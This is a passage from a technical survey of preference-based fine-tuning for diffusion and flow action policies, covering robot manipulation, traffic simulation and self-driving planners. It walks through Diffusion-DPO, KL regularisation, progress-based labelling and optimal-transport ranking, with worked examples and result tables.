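Suppose the chunk is the single number 2, the noise is −1 and $\bar\alpha_k$ is 0.64. The network receives 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1. If it correctly predicts the noise as −1, solving the same equation for $A$ gives the original action, 2.

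To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each of K steps, usually adding a little fresh noise each time. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used this process to control robots. Its policy executes only part of each chunk before generating another from new observations, which keeps the motion smooth but lets the robot react. In a task where the arm could go around a block on the left or the right to push it, the policy learned both routes and kept to one within each attempt. The starting noise and the noise added later determine the route.

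A flow policy follows a more direct path. Its network learns to predict the velocity, $A - \epsilon$, along a straight line from noise $\epsilon$ to a recorded chunk $A$, given by $A^u = (1-u)\,\epsilon + uA$ as $u$ runs from 0 to 1. If the noise is −1 and the action is 2, the velocity is 3, so each of ten equal steps would move the sample by 0.3. According to *Flowing With Purpose* (2026), flow policies need fewer steps than diffusion policies and therefore act faster.

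Some models also generate longer plans by denoising. *Maximize Your Diffusion* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) distinguishes policies, which generate actions for the current situation, from planners, which generate a whole sequence of future states and actions.

### Why the probability is missing

A diffusion policy can reach the same action chunk through infinitely many sequences of noisy intermediate versions. The chunk's probability is the total over all these denoising paths, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network.

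A flow policy usually adds no noise after the start, so only one starting point leads to each chunk. The chunk's probability density still depends on how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the path between them. Calculating the density requires following the flow backwards and tracking volume changes in every dimension. Liu (2026), in *CrossVLA*, considers this too much computation to be practical. A single chunk for the two-armed robot in *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 dimensions.

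### Comparing denoising errors

Diffusion-DPO, a method from image generation, uses the denoising error instead. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) outlines how it follows from DPO. The derivation starts by comparing whole denoising paths. The log-ratio of a path is the sum of the log-ratios of its denoising steps, just as the log-ratio of a trajectory is the sum of the log-ratios of its actions.

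Three simplifications make the loss computable. The first moves the average over steps outside the function $-\log\sigma$, which gives an upper bound on the loss and lets training use one random step at a time. The second deals with the problem that a recorded action comes without a denoising path. Instead of working out which paths could have produced it, the method adds noise to the action, as in ordinary diffusion training. The third replaces the log-probability of each step with a squared error. The result is

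$$L_{\text{Diff-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{k,\epsilon}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta K\omega_k\big(D(A_w) - D(A_l)\big)\Big), \qquad D(A) = e_{\mathrm{ref}}(A) - e_\pi(A)$$

where $\omega_k$ is a weight for the noise level. $D(A)$ replaces the log-ratio. It is positive if the new policy removes noise from the action better than the reference policy does. Both policies receive the same noise, so the difference does not depend on one of them getting an easier example. For a longer segment, one adds up $D$ over its chunks.

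Suppose the reference policy has an error of 0.50 on both actions, and the new policy has errors of 0.45 on the preferred one and 0.60 on the rejected one. The difference between the two values of $D$ is 0.15. With $\beta K\omega_k = 10$, the loss is 0.20, down from 0.69 at the start. Errors of 0.60 and 0.75 would give the same loss, although the new policy would be worse than the reference at reproducing both actions.

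The noising shortcut is accurate only when the policy's own denoising paths resemble the paths that artificial noise creates. The D3PO variant avoids this shortcut by taking noisy samples from the model's own denoising process (*Alignment of Diffusion Models*, 2024).

### Adding up the denoising steps

If the policy generated the action itself, the software can store the path it took. Each step of a diffusion policy draws the next version from a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a known spread $s_k$, so its log-ratio is exact:

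$$\log\frac{p_\pi(A^{k-1}\mid A^k,h)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(A^{k-1}\mid A^k,h)} = \frac{\|A^{k-1}-\mu_{\mathrm{old}}\|^2 - \|A^{k-1}-\mu_\pi\|^2}{2s_k^2}$$

Summing the log-ratios of all the denoising steps gives the log-ratio of the path, but not of the finished action, which other paths could also have produced. This sum is again a difference between squared errors, but it uses the steps the policy actually took. The method cannot be applied to a human demonstration, which has no stored path, or to a flow policy whose steps contain no randomness.

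*Beyond Imitation* (Sheng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used this sum to train a navigation policy with GRPO. For each observation, the policy generated a group of 16 plans, each with 24 waypoints. A program scored each plan, without executing it, for progress, smoothness and collisions with obstacles in the depth image.

On scenes absent from training, the success rate rose from 52.0 to 58.7 per cent when only the last seven of the ten denoising steps were used. Using all ten gave 53.2 per cent, and using three gave 56.7. Sheng and colleagues explain that the earliest steps are mostly random noise, so they make the log-ratio less reliable and reveal little about the final path. A physical four-legged robot succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, up from 10 of 20 before training, but these are too few trials to establish the size of the improvement.

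### DPO on a flow policy

For flow policies, Liu replaces the log-probability with the negative squared error in the predicted velocity, averaged over four points between noise and action. The new and reference policies receive the same starting noise. Liu tested this on π0.5 with about 200 preference pairs for each of four LIBERO task groups. The pairs came from rollouts of the supervised model with varying amounts of noise added to its actions.

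| LIBERO tasks | Published supervised score | Liu's rerun of the supervised model | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Object | 98.2 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Goal | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Long tasks | 92.4 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

Liu reports an average gain of 1.15 points over the published scores. Compared with Liu's own rerun of the same model, the gain is zero in every group. The experiment shows that DPO with this substitute can run without damaging the policy, but it doesn't show an improvement. The supervised model left little room for improvement, and each score comes from only 50 trials.

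The same work also compares DPO with GRPO, but only on the Spatial tasks. GRPO raised the success rate by 2 points, less than DPO did. A gain of 2 points is one more success in 50 trials. The policy must have been the token-based OpenVLA, since π0.5 had already reached 100 per cent on those tasks. With DPO, OpenVLA gained 6 points in a single run, and a version with a different adapter (a small set of trainable weights) gained 2.7 points across three pooled runs. Liu acknowledges exploring GRPO's reward design too little for a fair comparison and leaves tests of GRPO on flow policies to future work.

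### Keeping actions close to the data

In the example above, a policy's loss fell while the policy got worse at both actions. Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) found that this can ruin a diffusion policy, and proposed reversing the direction of the KL penalty (*Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*).

The usual penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is the reverse KL. It averages over the new policy's actions, while the forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference policy's actions. If a new policy takes actions the reference never takes half the time, and otherwise behaves as before, the reverse KL is infinite but the forward KL is only $\log 2$, or 0.69. When computed exactly, the reverse penalty should therefore protect better against actions outside the data.

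The argument for the forward KL concerns how each penalty enters the training loss. In Diffusion-DPO, the reverse penalty survives only as the reference policy's errors, which are fixed numbers. They change how strongly each pair affects training, but they do not stop the new policy's errors from rising on both sides. The forward penalty becomes the average denoising error on recorded data, $\bar e_\pi$, which training can reduce directly. Shan and colleagues' loss, FKPD, is

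$$L_{\mathrm{FKPD}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\rho\big(e_\pi(A_l) - e_\pi(A_w) - \mu(\bar e_\pi - b)\big)\Big)$$

where $\rho$ scales the scores, $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty and b is a constant that keeps the penalty near zero. The penalty is the ordinary imitation loss placed inside the sigmoid.

The next table shows how much preference training changed each policy's success rate or return, relative to its starting value. The first three tasks are from Meta-World, and the others use D4RL's recorded movements of simulated robots.

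| Task | Forward KL, % | Reverse KL, % | No KL, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | +40.0 | +21.7 | −42.1 |
| Open a drawer | +47.2 | +6.9 | −73.7 |
| Press a button | +58.6 | +60.9 | −100.0 |
| Walker | +75.4 | −88.7 | −95.1 |
| Hopper | +64.8 | −33.9 | −98.4 |
| Half-cheetah | +14.9 | −45.3 | −100.6 |

With the reverse KL penalty, the policy learned to rank preferred segments above rejected ones, but its denoising error rose on both. The forward penalty kept both errors close to their original values. These results support adding an explicit imitation term, but they are weaker evidence about which KL direction is better, because the reverse penalty was only the approximation used in Diffusion-DPO.

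Shan and colleagues also compared FKPD with earlier methods on the six Meta-World tasks that Hejna and colleagues used for CPL. A program supplied the preferences. With sparse comparisons, FKPD had the highest success rate on four tasks and averaged 71.3 per cent, compared with 67.9 for CPL, 63.1 for P-IQL and 51.4 for supervised fine-tuning. CPL used a simpler policy that outputs a single bell curve, so part of FKPD's lead may come from the diffusion model.

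### The same problem on a real robot

Wu and colleagues trained flow-based vision-language-action models on a two-armed robot. When the robot was about to fail, an operator moved it back to an earlier position, restored the scene and demonstrated the right movement. The failed segment and the correction formed a preference pair with the same starting state.

Their loss compares flow errors as DPO does, and adds a supervised loss on the preferred action and a regulariser for each action in the pair:

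$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(r) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-r)$$

Here r is the implied score, which depends on how much the new policy's flow error differs from the reference policy's. The regulariser is smallest when r is zero and grows as r moves away from zero in either direction, so training cannot keep widening the gap between two trajectories' scores by pushing both down.

An ablation on one packaging task measured success rates with objects in familiar positions and in areas the training demonstrations had never covered.

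| Training loss | Familiar positions, % | New positions, % |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 13 | 5 |
| DPO and imitation | 87 | 70 |
| Imitation only | 90 | 75 |
| DPO and regulariser | 88 | 81 |
| All three | 94 | 91 |

Plain DPO almost destroyed the policy, even though the preferred action's score stayed above the rejected one's throughout training. Combining imitation with unregularised DPO did slightly worse than imitation alone. With the regulariser, the preferences helped, especially in new positions, where the failed movements gave the policy information that the corrections lacked.

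The method also beat whole-trajectory preference training by 3 to 7 points on all four of the robot's tasks. Wu and colleagues argue that a trajectory label gives each state too weak a signal. Their method compares actions state by state, using synthetic motions that lead from points on the failed path to the corrected one. These extra motions may also have helped, so the gain can't be attributed to the state-by-state comparison alone.

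### Combining several ways to raise the reward

Huh and Mohapatra trained a diffusion model with reinforcement learning to raise the reward of its samples, then with Diffusion-DPO to contrast higher- and lower-reward samples, and then with supervised fine-tuning to imitate the best ones. They repeated this sequence until the gains levelled off after two or three passes. They also used a technique called cascading, in which a second diffusion model takes a sample from the first and generates one with a higher reward. A value function learned from recorded data supplied the rewards, so no human judged which samples were better.

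For planners, the average return rose by 43 per cent across tasks and model types. One planner's score on the medium-quality Hopper data rose from 52.9 to 89.5. Another test used a diffusion policy for placing a square nut on a rod, trained on demonstrations of mixed quality. Its score rose from 0.40 to 0.67 when it averaged its candidate actions, and from 0.58 to 0.93 when the value function selected one.

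The main results cover only the complete procedure, so they do not show what DPO contributed. Huh and Mohapatra also left out some runs in which training collapsed, mostly during reinforcement learning, so the reported gains probably overstate what a typical run achieves.

Training made the models' output much less varied. For planners, the standard deviation of returns across trials fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. Rewarding variety to counter this reduced the average improvement on the D4RL tasks from 32.2 to 20.3 per cent. Less variety helps policies that average their candidate actions, since the average of two good routes can be a bad one, but it also removes alternatives that the robot might need when its usual route is blocked.

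### Scoring progress against a few demonstrations

The operator in Wu and colleagues' experiments had to watch the robot and correct its mistakes. Other methods generate labels automatically. *NeurRAFT* (2026), for instance, trains a motion planner on preferences for plans that stay farther from obstacles. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, October 2026) describes PGPG, which labels segments by how much they advance a task.

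PGPG measures progress with ordered coverage alignment (ORCA), which treats each frame of a demonstration as a subgoal and checks whether the rollout reached the subgoals in order. An image encoder first turns every frame into an embedding. The match between frame t of the rollout and frame j of the demonstration, $P_{t,j}$, is close to 1 if their embeddings are similar and close to 0 if they are not. The coverage of the first j subgoals by time t is

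$$C_{t,j} = \max\big(C_{t-1,j},\; C_{t,j-1}\,P_{t,j}\big)$$

The first option keeps the coverage achieved earlier. The second extends the coverage of the previous subgoals by matching the current frame to subgoal j. For a demonstration with N frames, the progress score is $R_t = C_{t,N-1}\,P_{t,N}$, so the score is high only if the robot has covered all earlier subgoals and is at the goal now.

If a demonstration has three frames, and a good match scores 0.9 and a poor one 0.1, then a rollout that reaches all three subgoals in order has progress scores of 0.009, 0.081 and 0.729. A rollout that stays at the first subgoal for two steps and then jumps to the last finishes with only 0.081, even though its final frame matches the last subgoal. Speed matters little, because waiting at a subgoal doesn't reduce the rollout's coverage.

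Under Luu and colleagues' formula, the progress score falls if the robot leaves the goal. This is useful because a segment in which the robot undoes its work then gets a negative score. They describe the score as never decreasing, but that is true only of the coverage.

### Drawing and filtering the preference pairs

To label a pair of segments, PGPG subtracts the progress score just before each segment from the score at its end. If it added up the scores within each segment instead, a robot that stood still for ten steps at a score of 0.7 would get a total of 7 and be preferred to one that advanced steadily from 0 to 0.6.

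PGPG scores each segment against 10 to 40 reference demonstrations and keeps the highest score, so a robot can follow one expert's strategy at first and another's later. PGPG then draws 10,000 to 30,000 random pairs of segments from the rollouts and demonstrations, and discards those whose scores differ by less than a threshold of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.6. A higher threshold makes the labels more accurate but leaves fewer pairs. In the three-frame example, most of the score comes from the last step, so a high threshold may mainly select pairs in which one segment finishes the task.

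Because randomly drawn segments start in different states, training uses contrastive preference learning (CPL) with a reference policy added. Differences in denoising error replace the log-ratios for diffusion policies, and differences in velocity error replace them for flow policies. To save memory, the loss covers only chunks that do not overlap.

### Results with diffusion and flow policies

The main experiments used five simulated Robomimic tasks, ranging from lifting a cube to assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it. Luu and colleagues trained each policy until it succeeded about 40 per cent of the time, then collected 500 rollouts per task. With both diffusion and flow policies, PGPG had a higher average success rate than supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations and all rollouts. It also beat filtered cloning, which imitates only the demonstrations and the successful rollouts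 and needs the simulator to identify the successes.

The choice of progress measure greatly affected the diffusion policy's success rate, which the table averages over the five tasks. Dynamic time warping aligns two sequences that run at different speeds, and temporal optimal transport matches their frames so that the total mismatch is smallest.

| Measure | Scores added up, % | Change in score, % |
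|---|---|---|
| Temporal optimal transport | 42.2 | 58.0 |
| Dynamic time warping | 61.7 | 58.1 |
| ORCA | 46.7 | 74.5 |

ORCA was better than dynamic time warping only when PGPG used the change in score. The method also depended on the image encoder. On the task of placing a square nut on a rod, replacing the encoder with either of two alternatives reduced the success rate from 72.0 per cent to 52.7 or 42.7 per cent.

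The demonstrations were useful in the training pairs as well as for scoring rollouts. When Luu and colleagues removed them from the pairs and used them only for scoring, the success rate at lifting a cube fell to 32.7 per cent, below the original policy's 44.0. On two other tasks, training on rollouts alone improved the policy, but less than training on both rollouts and demonstrations.

A second experiment gives a clearer comparison with supervised fine-tuning. Luu and colleagues trained GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model with 3 billion parameters and a flow-based action head, on ten long LIBERO tasks. They had only five demonstrations and 20 rollouts per task. PGPG produced 47,878 preference pairs from this data, each comparing two segments that started at about the same level of progress.

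| LIBERO tasks | Original policy, % | Filtered cloning, % | PGPG, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and tomato sauce in a basket | 18.0 | 37.3 | 64.7 |
| Soup and cream cheese in a basket | 40.0 | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Book in the back of a caddy | 53.3 | 72.7 | 58.7 |
| Two moka pots on a stove | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Average of all ten | 50.5 | 64.8 | 72.1 |

PGPG beat filtered cloning by an average of 7.3 points, with a reported uncertainty of 3.6, and did best on seven of the ten tasks. Filtered cloning could use only the 75 successful rollouts, while PGPG also learned from partial progress in the other 125. Learning from partial progress was not enough for the moka pot task, where none of the 20 rollouts had succeeded. Luu and colleagues warn that the progress score may be misleading when objects hide one another or when a robot must undo a step before continuing.

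## Traffic and driving models ranked against recorded drives

PGPG scores a robot's rollouts by checking whether they reach the stages of a demonstration in order. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (Tian and Goel, 2025) also ranks rollouts by comparing them with recordings, but its measure does not depend on order. The paper's model simulates traffic. Developers of self-driving cars use such simulators to test situations that are rare or dangerous on real roads, so the simulated road users have to behave like real ones.

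Realistic behaviour is hard to define by a rule, and earlier work relied on human judges. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (2023) introduced *TrafficRLHF*, which fitted a reward model to people's preferences. Tian and Goel measured how long such judgements take by having five people rank 500 pairs of simulations. Ranking a pair took an average of 0.7 seconds with one road user in the scene and 42.1 seconds with 80. Labelling all the pairs in their own experiment would have taken one person an estimated 633 days. They instead used the recorded drives in the training data, which needed no extra labelling.

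### How the model generates traffic

The task comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition run by the driverless-car company Waymo. A model receives a map and about one second of recorded movement, and continues the scene for eight seconds. According to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), the model must produce 32 versions of those eight seconds, each with 80 positions and headings for each of up to 128 road users.

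Tian and Goel used a small model with 1 million parameters, based on the earlier MotionLM design. Encoders convert the road map, the traffic lights and each road user's past movement into embeddings, and a transformer combines them. The model then generates motion as tokens, each standing for one of 169 acceleration settings. An action is the set of tokens for all road users at one step. The model first learned to imitate recorded scenes, and this version served as the reference policy.

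This setting avoids several problems that affected other agents. The model moves every road user, so nothing outside it responds unpredictably during a rollout, and the luck term in the loss is zero. All rollouts of a scene also start from the same situation and have the same length.

### Two measures of distance from a recording

Average displacement error (ADE) is the average distance between a road user's simulated and recorded positions at the same moment. It counts every difference from the recording as an error. If a simulated car leaves a junction two seconds late and then drives at the recorded speed of 10 metres per second, it stays 20 metres behind its recorded position, even though leaving late may be realistic.

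Tian and Goel instead describe each road user at each step by five features.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Collision status | 10 |
| Distance to the road boundary | 5 |
| Smallest clearance to other road users | 2 |
| Control effort | 1 |
| Speed | 1 |

They then compare the occupancy measures of the rollout and the recording, which here means how often each combination of features occurs. The comparison uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Each of the T steps in the rollout carries a weight of 1/T, and a plan $\mu$ assigns this weight to steps of the recording. The cost of matching two steps is the weighted difference between their features. Adding up the cheapest plans for all N road users gives

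$$d(\tau, \tau_{\mathrm{rec}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{\mu}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T} \mu_{t,t'}\; c\big(\phi^i_t,\, \phi^{i,\mathrm{rec}}_{t'}\big)$$

where $\phi^i_t$ is the list of features for road user i at step t, c is the cost, and every row and column of $\mu$ adds up to 1/T.

Suppose speed is the only feature, the recorded speeds are 10, 0 and 10, and the generated speeds are 10, 10 and 0. Step by step, the speeds differ by 0, 10 and 10, an average of 6.67. Optimal transport matches the generated 0 with the recorded 0 and each generated 10 with a recorded 10, so the transport distance is 0.

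The distance therefore tolerates a shift in time, such as a car braking a second later than the real one did, but it takes no account of order. A car that waits at a red light and then crosses the junction can have the same speeds as one that runs the light and then stops. None of the other features describes traffic lights, so they would separate the two only if running the light led to something they do measure, such as a collision or a near miss. The features also leave out position, so a left turn can match a recorded right turn if it is equally smooth and safe.

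### Realism and the transport distance

The challenge measures realism over all 32 rollouts of a scene. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) describes how the simulated values of each feature form a histogram with 20 bins. The score depends on the share of simulated values that fall in the same bin as the recorded one. A geometric mean over road users and time steps gives a score for each feature, and a weighted sum of these gives the realism score. A simulator scores high if its rollouts cover the plausible futures and the real one is among them.

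To test their transport distance, Tian and Goel sampled 128 rollouts per scene and sorted them from nearest to farthest from the recorded drive. They calculated the realism of rollouts 1 to 32, 2 to 33 and so on. Realism followed the transport distance more closely than it followed ADE, and reducing ADE improved realism only up to a point.

This test somewhat favours the transport distance because the realism score uses the same features and, as Ahmadi and colleagues note, also does not require a road user to match the recording at every time step. The result shows that the distance is a good guide to the challenge's score, which is only a proxy for what people would find realistic.

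### From 64 rollouts to 16 pairs

For each recorded scene, the reference policy generated 64 rollouts. Tian and Goel labeled the 16 closest to the recording as preferred and the 16 farthest from it as rejected, then paired the two groups and left out the 32 in between. They used the recording only to rank the rollouts, never as part of a pair.

The loss is contrastive preference learning with a reference policy, which amounts to trajectory-level DPO with a discount. The log-ratio at step t covers the tokens of all road users and is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so later steps count for less. The printed formula maximises this loss, which must be a mistake, because that would favour the rejected rollout.

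Credit assignment is harder here than for a single agent, because one label covers up to 128 road users. If one simulated car crashes and the others drive well, the whole rollout may be labeled rejected, and training then makes the good driving less likely too. This effect should average out over many pairs if good driving also appears in preferred rollouts.

### What the ranking changed

Tian and Goel compared their method with two alternatives. One used the same loss but ranked rollouts by average displacement error (ADE), and the other was supervised fine-tuning on the 32 best rollouts, chosen by either their own measure or ADE. Minimum displacement error is the ADE of the rollout closest to the recording, so lower is better.

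| Training | Realism | Map compliance | Minimum displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.721 | 0.815 | 1.398 |
| Preferences ranked by ADE | 0.714 | 0.812 | 1.379 |
| Imitation of the best rollouts by ADE | 0.715 | 0.816 | 1.392 |
| Imitation of the best rollouts by transport distance | 0.723 | 0.826 | 1.428 |
| Preferences ranked by transport distance | 0.739 | 0.867 | 1.413 |

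Ranking by ADE reduced the displacement error but made the trajectories less realistic, while ranking by transport distance improved realism and slightly increased the displacement error. Most of the improvement in realism came from map compliance, which covers features such as the distance to the road boundary. The kinematic score, which covers speed and acceleration, hardly changed (from 0.417 to 0.415).

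Imitation and preference training started from the same ranking, but imitation gained only 0.002. It made the rejected rollouts more likely as well as the preferred ones, probably because both came from the same model and had much in common. Preference training made the preferred rollouts more likely and the rejected ones less likely. In the Minecraft agents, too, imitating good rollouts failed to suppress a common but poor behaviour.

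The trained model still scored below larger models. BehaviorGPT, with 3 million parameters, scored 0.747, and SMART, with 102 million, scored 0.761. Tian and Goel attribute the gap to the size and design of their reference policy and expect their method to help larger models, but they did not test this.

### Why preferring the recording did worse

A simpler method treats the recording as the preferred side of every pair and a rollout as the rejected side. ETO built most of its pairs for text agents in a similar way, but it first checked that the expert had earned the higher reward. Traffic has no such check, and a rollout may be just as realistic as the recording.

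Tian and Goel tested this version with the same number of pairs. Realism was 0.720, slightly below the reference policy's 0.721, and the minimum displacement error rose to 1.539. They also measured how often each trained model gave a higher probability to the rollout nearer the recording. Their own method did this for 84 per cent of pairs, compared with 52 per cent for the simpler version, little better than guessing. This test favours their method, which trained on the same kind of ranking, but their method also scored higher on realism.

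Pretraining had already made the recordings much more likely than the rollouts. Preference training then made the recordings even more likely but barely changed the probabilities of good and bad rollouts. The model could reduce the loss without learning which of its own rollouts were better.

In a separate experiment, Tian and Goel trained a network to tell recordings from rollouts, which it did with 83 per cent accuracy, and then used it to rank pairs of rollouts. The network relied heavily on smoothness, because real vehicles move smoothly while the model's tokens can produce zigzags. It gave a zigzagging but otherwise human-like simulation a 19 per cent chance of being preferred, and a smooth one in which vehicles got stuck on the road an 88 per cent chance. When all preferred examples come from one source and all rejected examples from another, training can reward any difference between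 the sources.

Ranking rollouts against each other removes this shortcut, because both rollouts come from the same model. Another remedy from language-model research is to fine-tune a second model on the demonstrations and prefer its outputs to the original model's. Tian and Goel object that this requires training an extra model, whose outputs may not always be better.

### Which features matter, and how many pairs

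Using only some of the features changed the results considerably.

| Features in the distance | Realism | Interaction score | Minimum displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision only | 0.724 | 0.788 | 1.527 |
| Progress only | 0.710 | 0.760 | 1.483 |
| Comfort only | 0.705 | 0.744 | 1.581 |
| All five | 0.739 | 0.786 | 1.413 |

Using collision status alone improved realism a little. Tian and Goel suggest that the reference policy already drove reasonably well but did too little to avoid collisions. Using progress or comfort alone lowered realism below the reference policy's 0.721, partly because collisions became more frequent. The method needs no human labels, but people must still choose suitable features and weights. Learned features might capture more, but Tian and Goel warn that they could also pick up accidental patterns.

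The number of preference pairs also mattered. With an average of half a pair per scene, training made the model less realistic than the reference policy, and the model improved only with more pairs. Tian and Goel attribute this to over-optimization, in which the model fits an incomplete preference signal too closely. They used KL divergence to measure how far the model had moved from the reference policy. With more pairs, moving the same distance brought a larger improvement, but moving too far eventually reduced performance. Small datasets also repeat more often during a training run of a given length, so ordinary overfitting may explain part of the effect.

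### Using realism as the reward

Ahmadi and colleagues criticise Tian and Goel's method for using only some of the rollouts it generates and for training on a fixed set of them. Their alternative, RLFTSim, uses online reinforcement learning with the challenge's realism score as the reward. Because the score describes a set of rollouts, they calculate how much each rollout contributes to it:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_{-j} - M_{-i}$$

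where $M_{-i}$ is the realism of the set without rollout i. Suppose a set has four rollouts, and leaving out each in turn gives scores of 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.72. The average is 0.72, so the rewards are +0.02, 0, −0.02 and 0. Leaving out the first rollout hurts the set most, so it earns the highest reward.

This raised the realism score of a small version of SMART from 0.7824 to 0.7867 on the challenge's private test. The scoring used the 2025 weights, so these numbers are not comparable with Tian and Goel's. In a separate comparison on validation scenes, the starting model scored 0.7804. Training with the realism reward raised this to 0.7830, while a reward based on displacement error gave 0.7801 and a reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road gave 0.7786. The standard error was about 0.0003, so the displacement reward made no measurable difference. Ahmadi and colleagues argue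 that once a simulated car is in danger, an abrupt return to its recorded path may not be the most realistic response.

Training directly on a test's score makes that score weaker evidence of real improvement. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that realism scores may be levelling off partly because the measure is inadequate. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that the model with the highest realism score in its comparison, 0.755, had a higher collision rate and completed fewer tasks than policies that had learned by driving among copies of themselves.

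### One car with several good paths

A traffic simulator should reproduce what people do, but a self-driving car should choose a good path, which may not be the one the recorded driver took. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the construction of preference pairs the central design choice in this field. They warn that pairs bring little benefit unless they expose real trade-offs, such as the one between safety and comfort.

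*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings to test planned paths. The dataset has 4,021 driving segments containing rare situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. In each rated segment, trained raters scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. They deducted two points for a safety problem, a broken law or a slow reaction, and one point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving.

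The rater feedback score compares a model's path with the rated ones after three and five seconds. A path close enough to a rated one receives its score s, and otherwise the score falls quickly:

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(\delta - 1,\; 0)}, \qquad \delta = \max\left(\frac{\text{distance along the road}}{\text{allowed distance along}},\; \frac{\text{distance sideways}}{\text{allowed distance sideways}}\right)$$

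At higher speeds, the allowed distances are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. At low speeds they are half as large. If a car at higher speed is 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 after three seconds have passed, it scores 6.3 for that path. Only the highest score from the three rated paths counts. The final score is the average of the scores at the two times, with a minimum of 4.

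*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the recorded drives themselves average only 8.13 on this measure, so raters often found fault with the recorded path or favoured paths unlike it. Xu, Lin and colleagues found that ADE correlated only mildly with the ratings across 19 competition entries, and one entry with a very low displacement error had one of the lower rater scores.

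Rowe and colleagues used the rater feedback score as a reward to train a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. Training on fewer than 500 rated scenes raised the model's test score from 7.91 to 7.99. Xu, Lin and colleagues contrast this result with AutoVLA, a competing entry that used average displacement error (ADE) as its reward and gained less from reinforcement learning. The two entries also had different training data, so the reward may not be the only cause of the difference.

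### A vision-language model as the judge

Human ratings are scarce, so Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose between paths. They first trained their driving model, also based on MotionLM, to predict the movements of a car and its seven nearest neighbours, then fine-tuned only its predictions for the car itself.

For each scene, the model proposes 12 paths. Gemini receives images from three forward-facing cameras at five moments, an overhead drawing of each path, the car's speed and its route. It answers a fixed series of questions about the road, the important objects, their likely movements and the risks, then picks the best path. That path is paired with each of the other 11 as the preferred one, and training averages the 11 DPO losses.

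Xu, Jerfel and colleagues checked Gemini's choices against the raters' scores before using them for training. On the main measure, the average rater feedback score, the paths Gemini chose did only slightly better than the paths to which the driving model gave the highest probability, scoring 7.30 compared with 7.23. The improvement was clearer in the average distance from the best-rated path, which fell from 3.19 to 2.95 metres.

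Training on these choices still helped, mostly in combination with imitation of the best-rated human path.

| Training | Rater feedback score | Displacement error, metres |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 7.29 | 3.19 |
| VL-DPO alone | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation of the best-rated path | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation and DPO on human ratings | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation and Gemini's recommended manoeuvre as an input | 8.06 | 2.72 |
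| Imitation and VL-DPO | 8.16 | 2.88 |

The headline improvement of 11.94 per cent compares the last row with the first, and imitation alone accounts for almost two thirds of it. Without imitation, VL-DPO improved the rater score slightly but moved the paths farther from the best-rated one. Robot policies also needed an imitation loss or a regulariser to keep DPO from damaging them.

Gemini's pairs led to a higher rater score than human preferences did, but also a larger displacement error. Each scene provided 11 pairs from Gemini and only three from human ratings, so the difference may come from the number of comparisons rather than the quality of Gemini's judgements. Giving the driving model a manoeuvre recommended by Gemini, such as "left lane change", worked almost as well as VL-DPO, but it requires running Gemini while the car is driving, whereas VL-DPO uses Gemini only to prepare the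 training data.

All 11 remaining paths also count as equally wrong in these pairs, so a path nearly identical to Gemini's choice is rejected just like one that leads into a parked car. Tian and Goel's objection to rejecting every rollout applies here in a milder form, though both sides of each pair come from the same model.

### Learning an aggressive driving style from people

People can also express preferences about driving style. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) wanted a planner that drives more assertively, for example by overtaking a cyclist instead of following behind. Their method, TrajHF, finetunes a diffusion model that generates a four-second path from camera images, laser scans and the car's recent movements.

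Labelling ordinary driving by style was inefficient because most moments don't show a clear style. The researchers instead took moments when a human driver had taken over from the automated system and sorted them into categories such as "too conservative". They used these to find similar scenes in a large collection of recordings. They then used rules to identify when the decisive manoeuvre began, and people checked a sample. This produced 4,489 clips of driving labelled as aggressive.

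TrajHF uses human judgement to select these clips but does not build preference pairs from them. Instead, the planner generates eight paths for each scene, and each path is rewarded for staying close to the recorded aggressive drive, both on average and at the end point. Training compares each reward with the average for its group, as in GRPO, and treats every denoising step as an action. A small cloning loss keeps the planner near its original behaviour.

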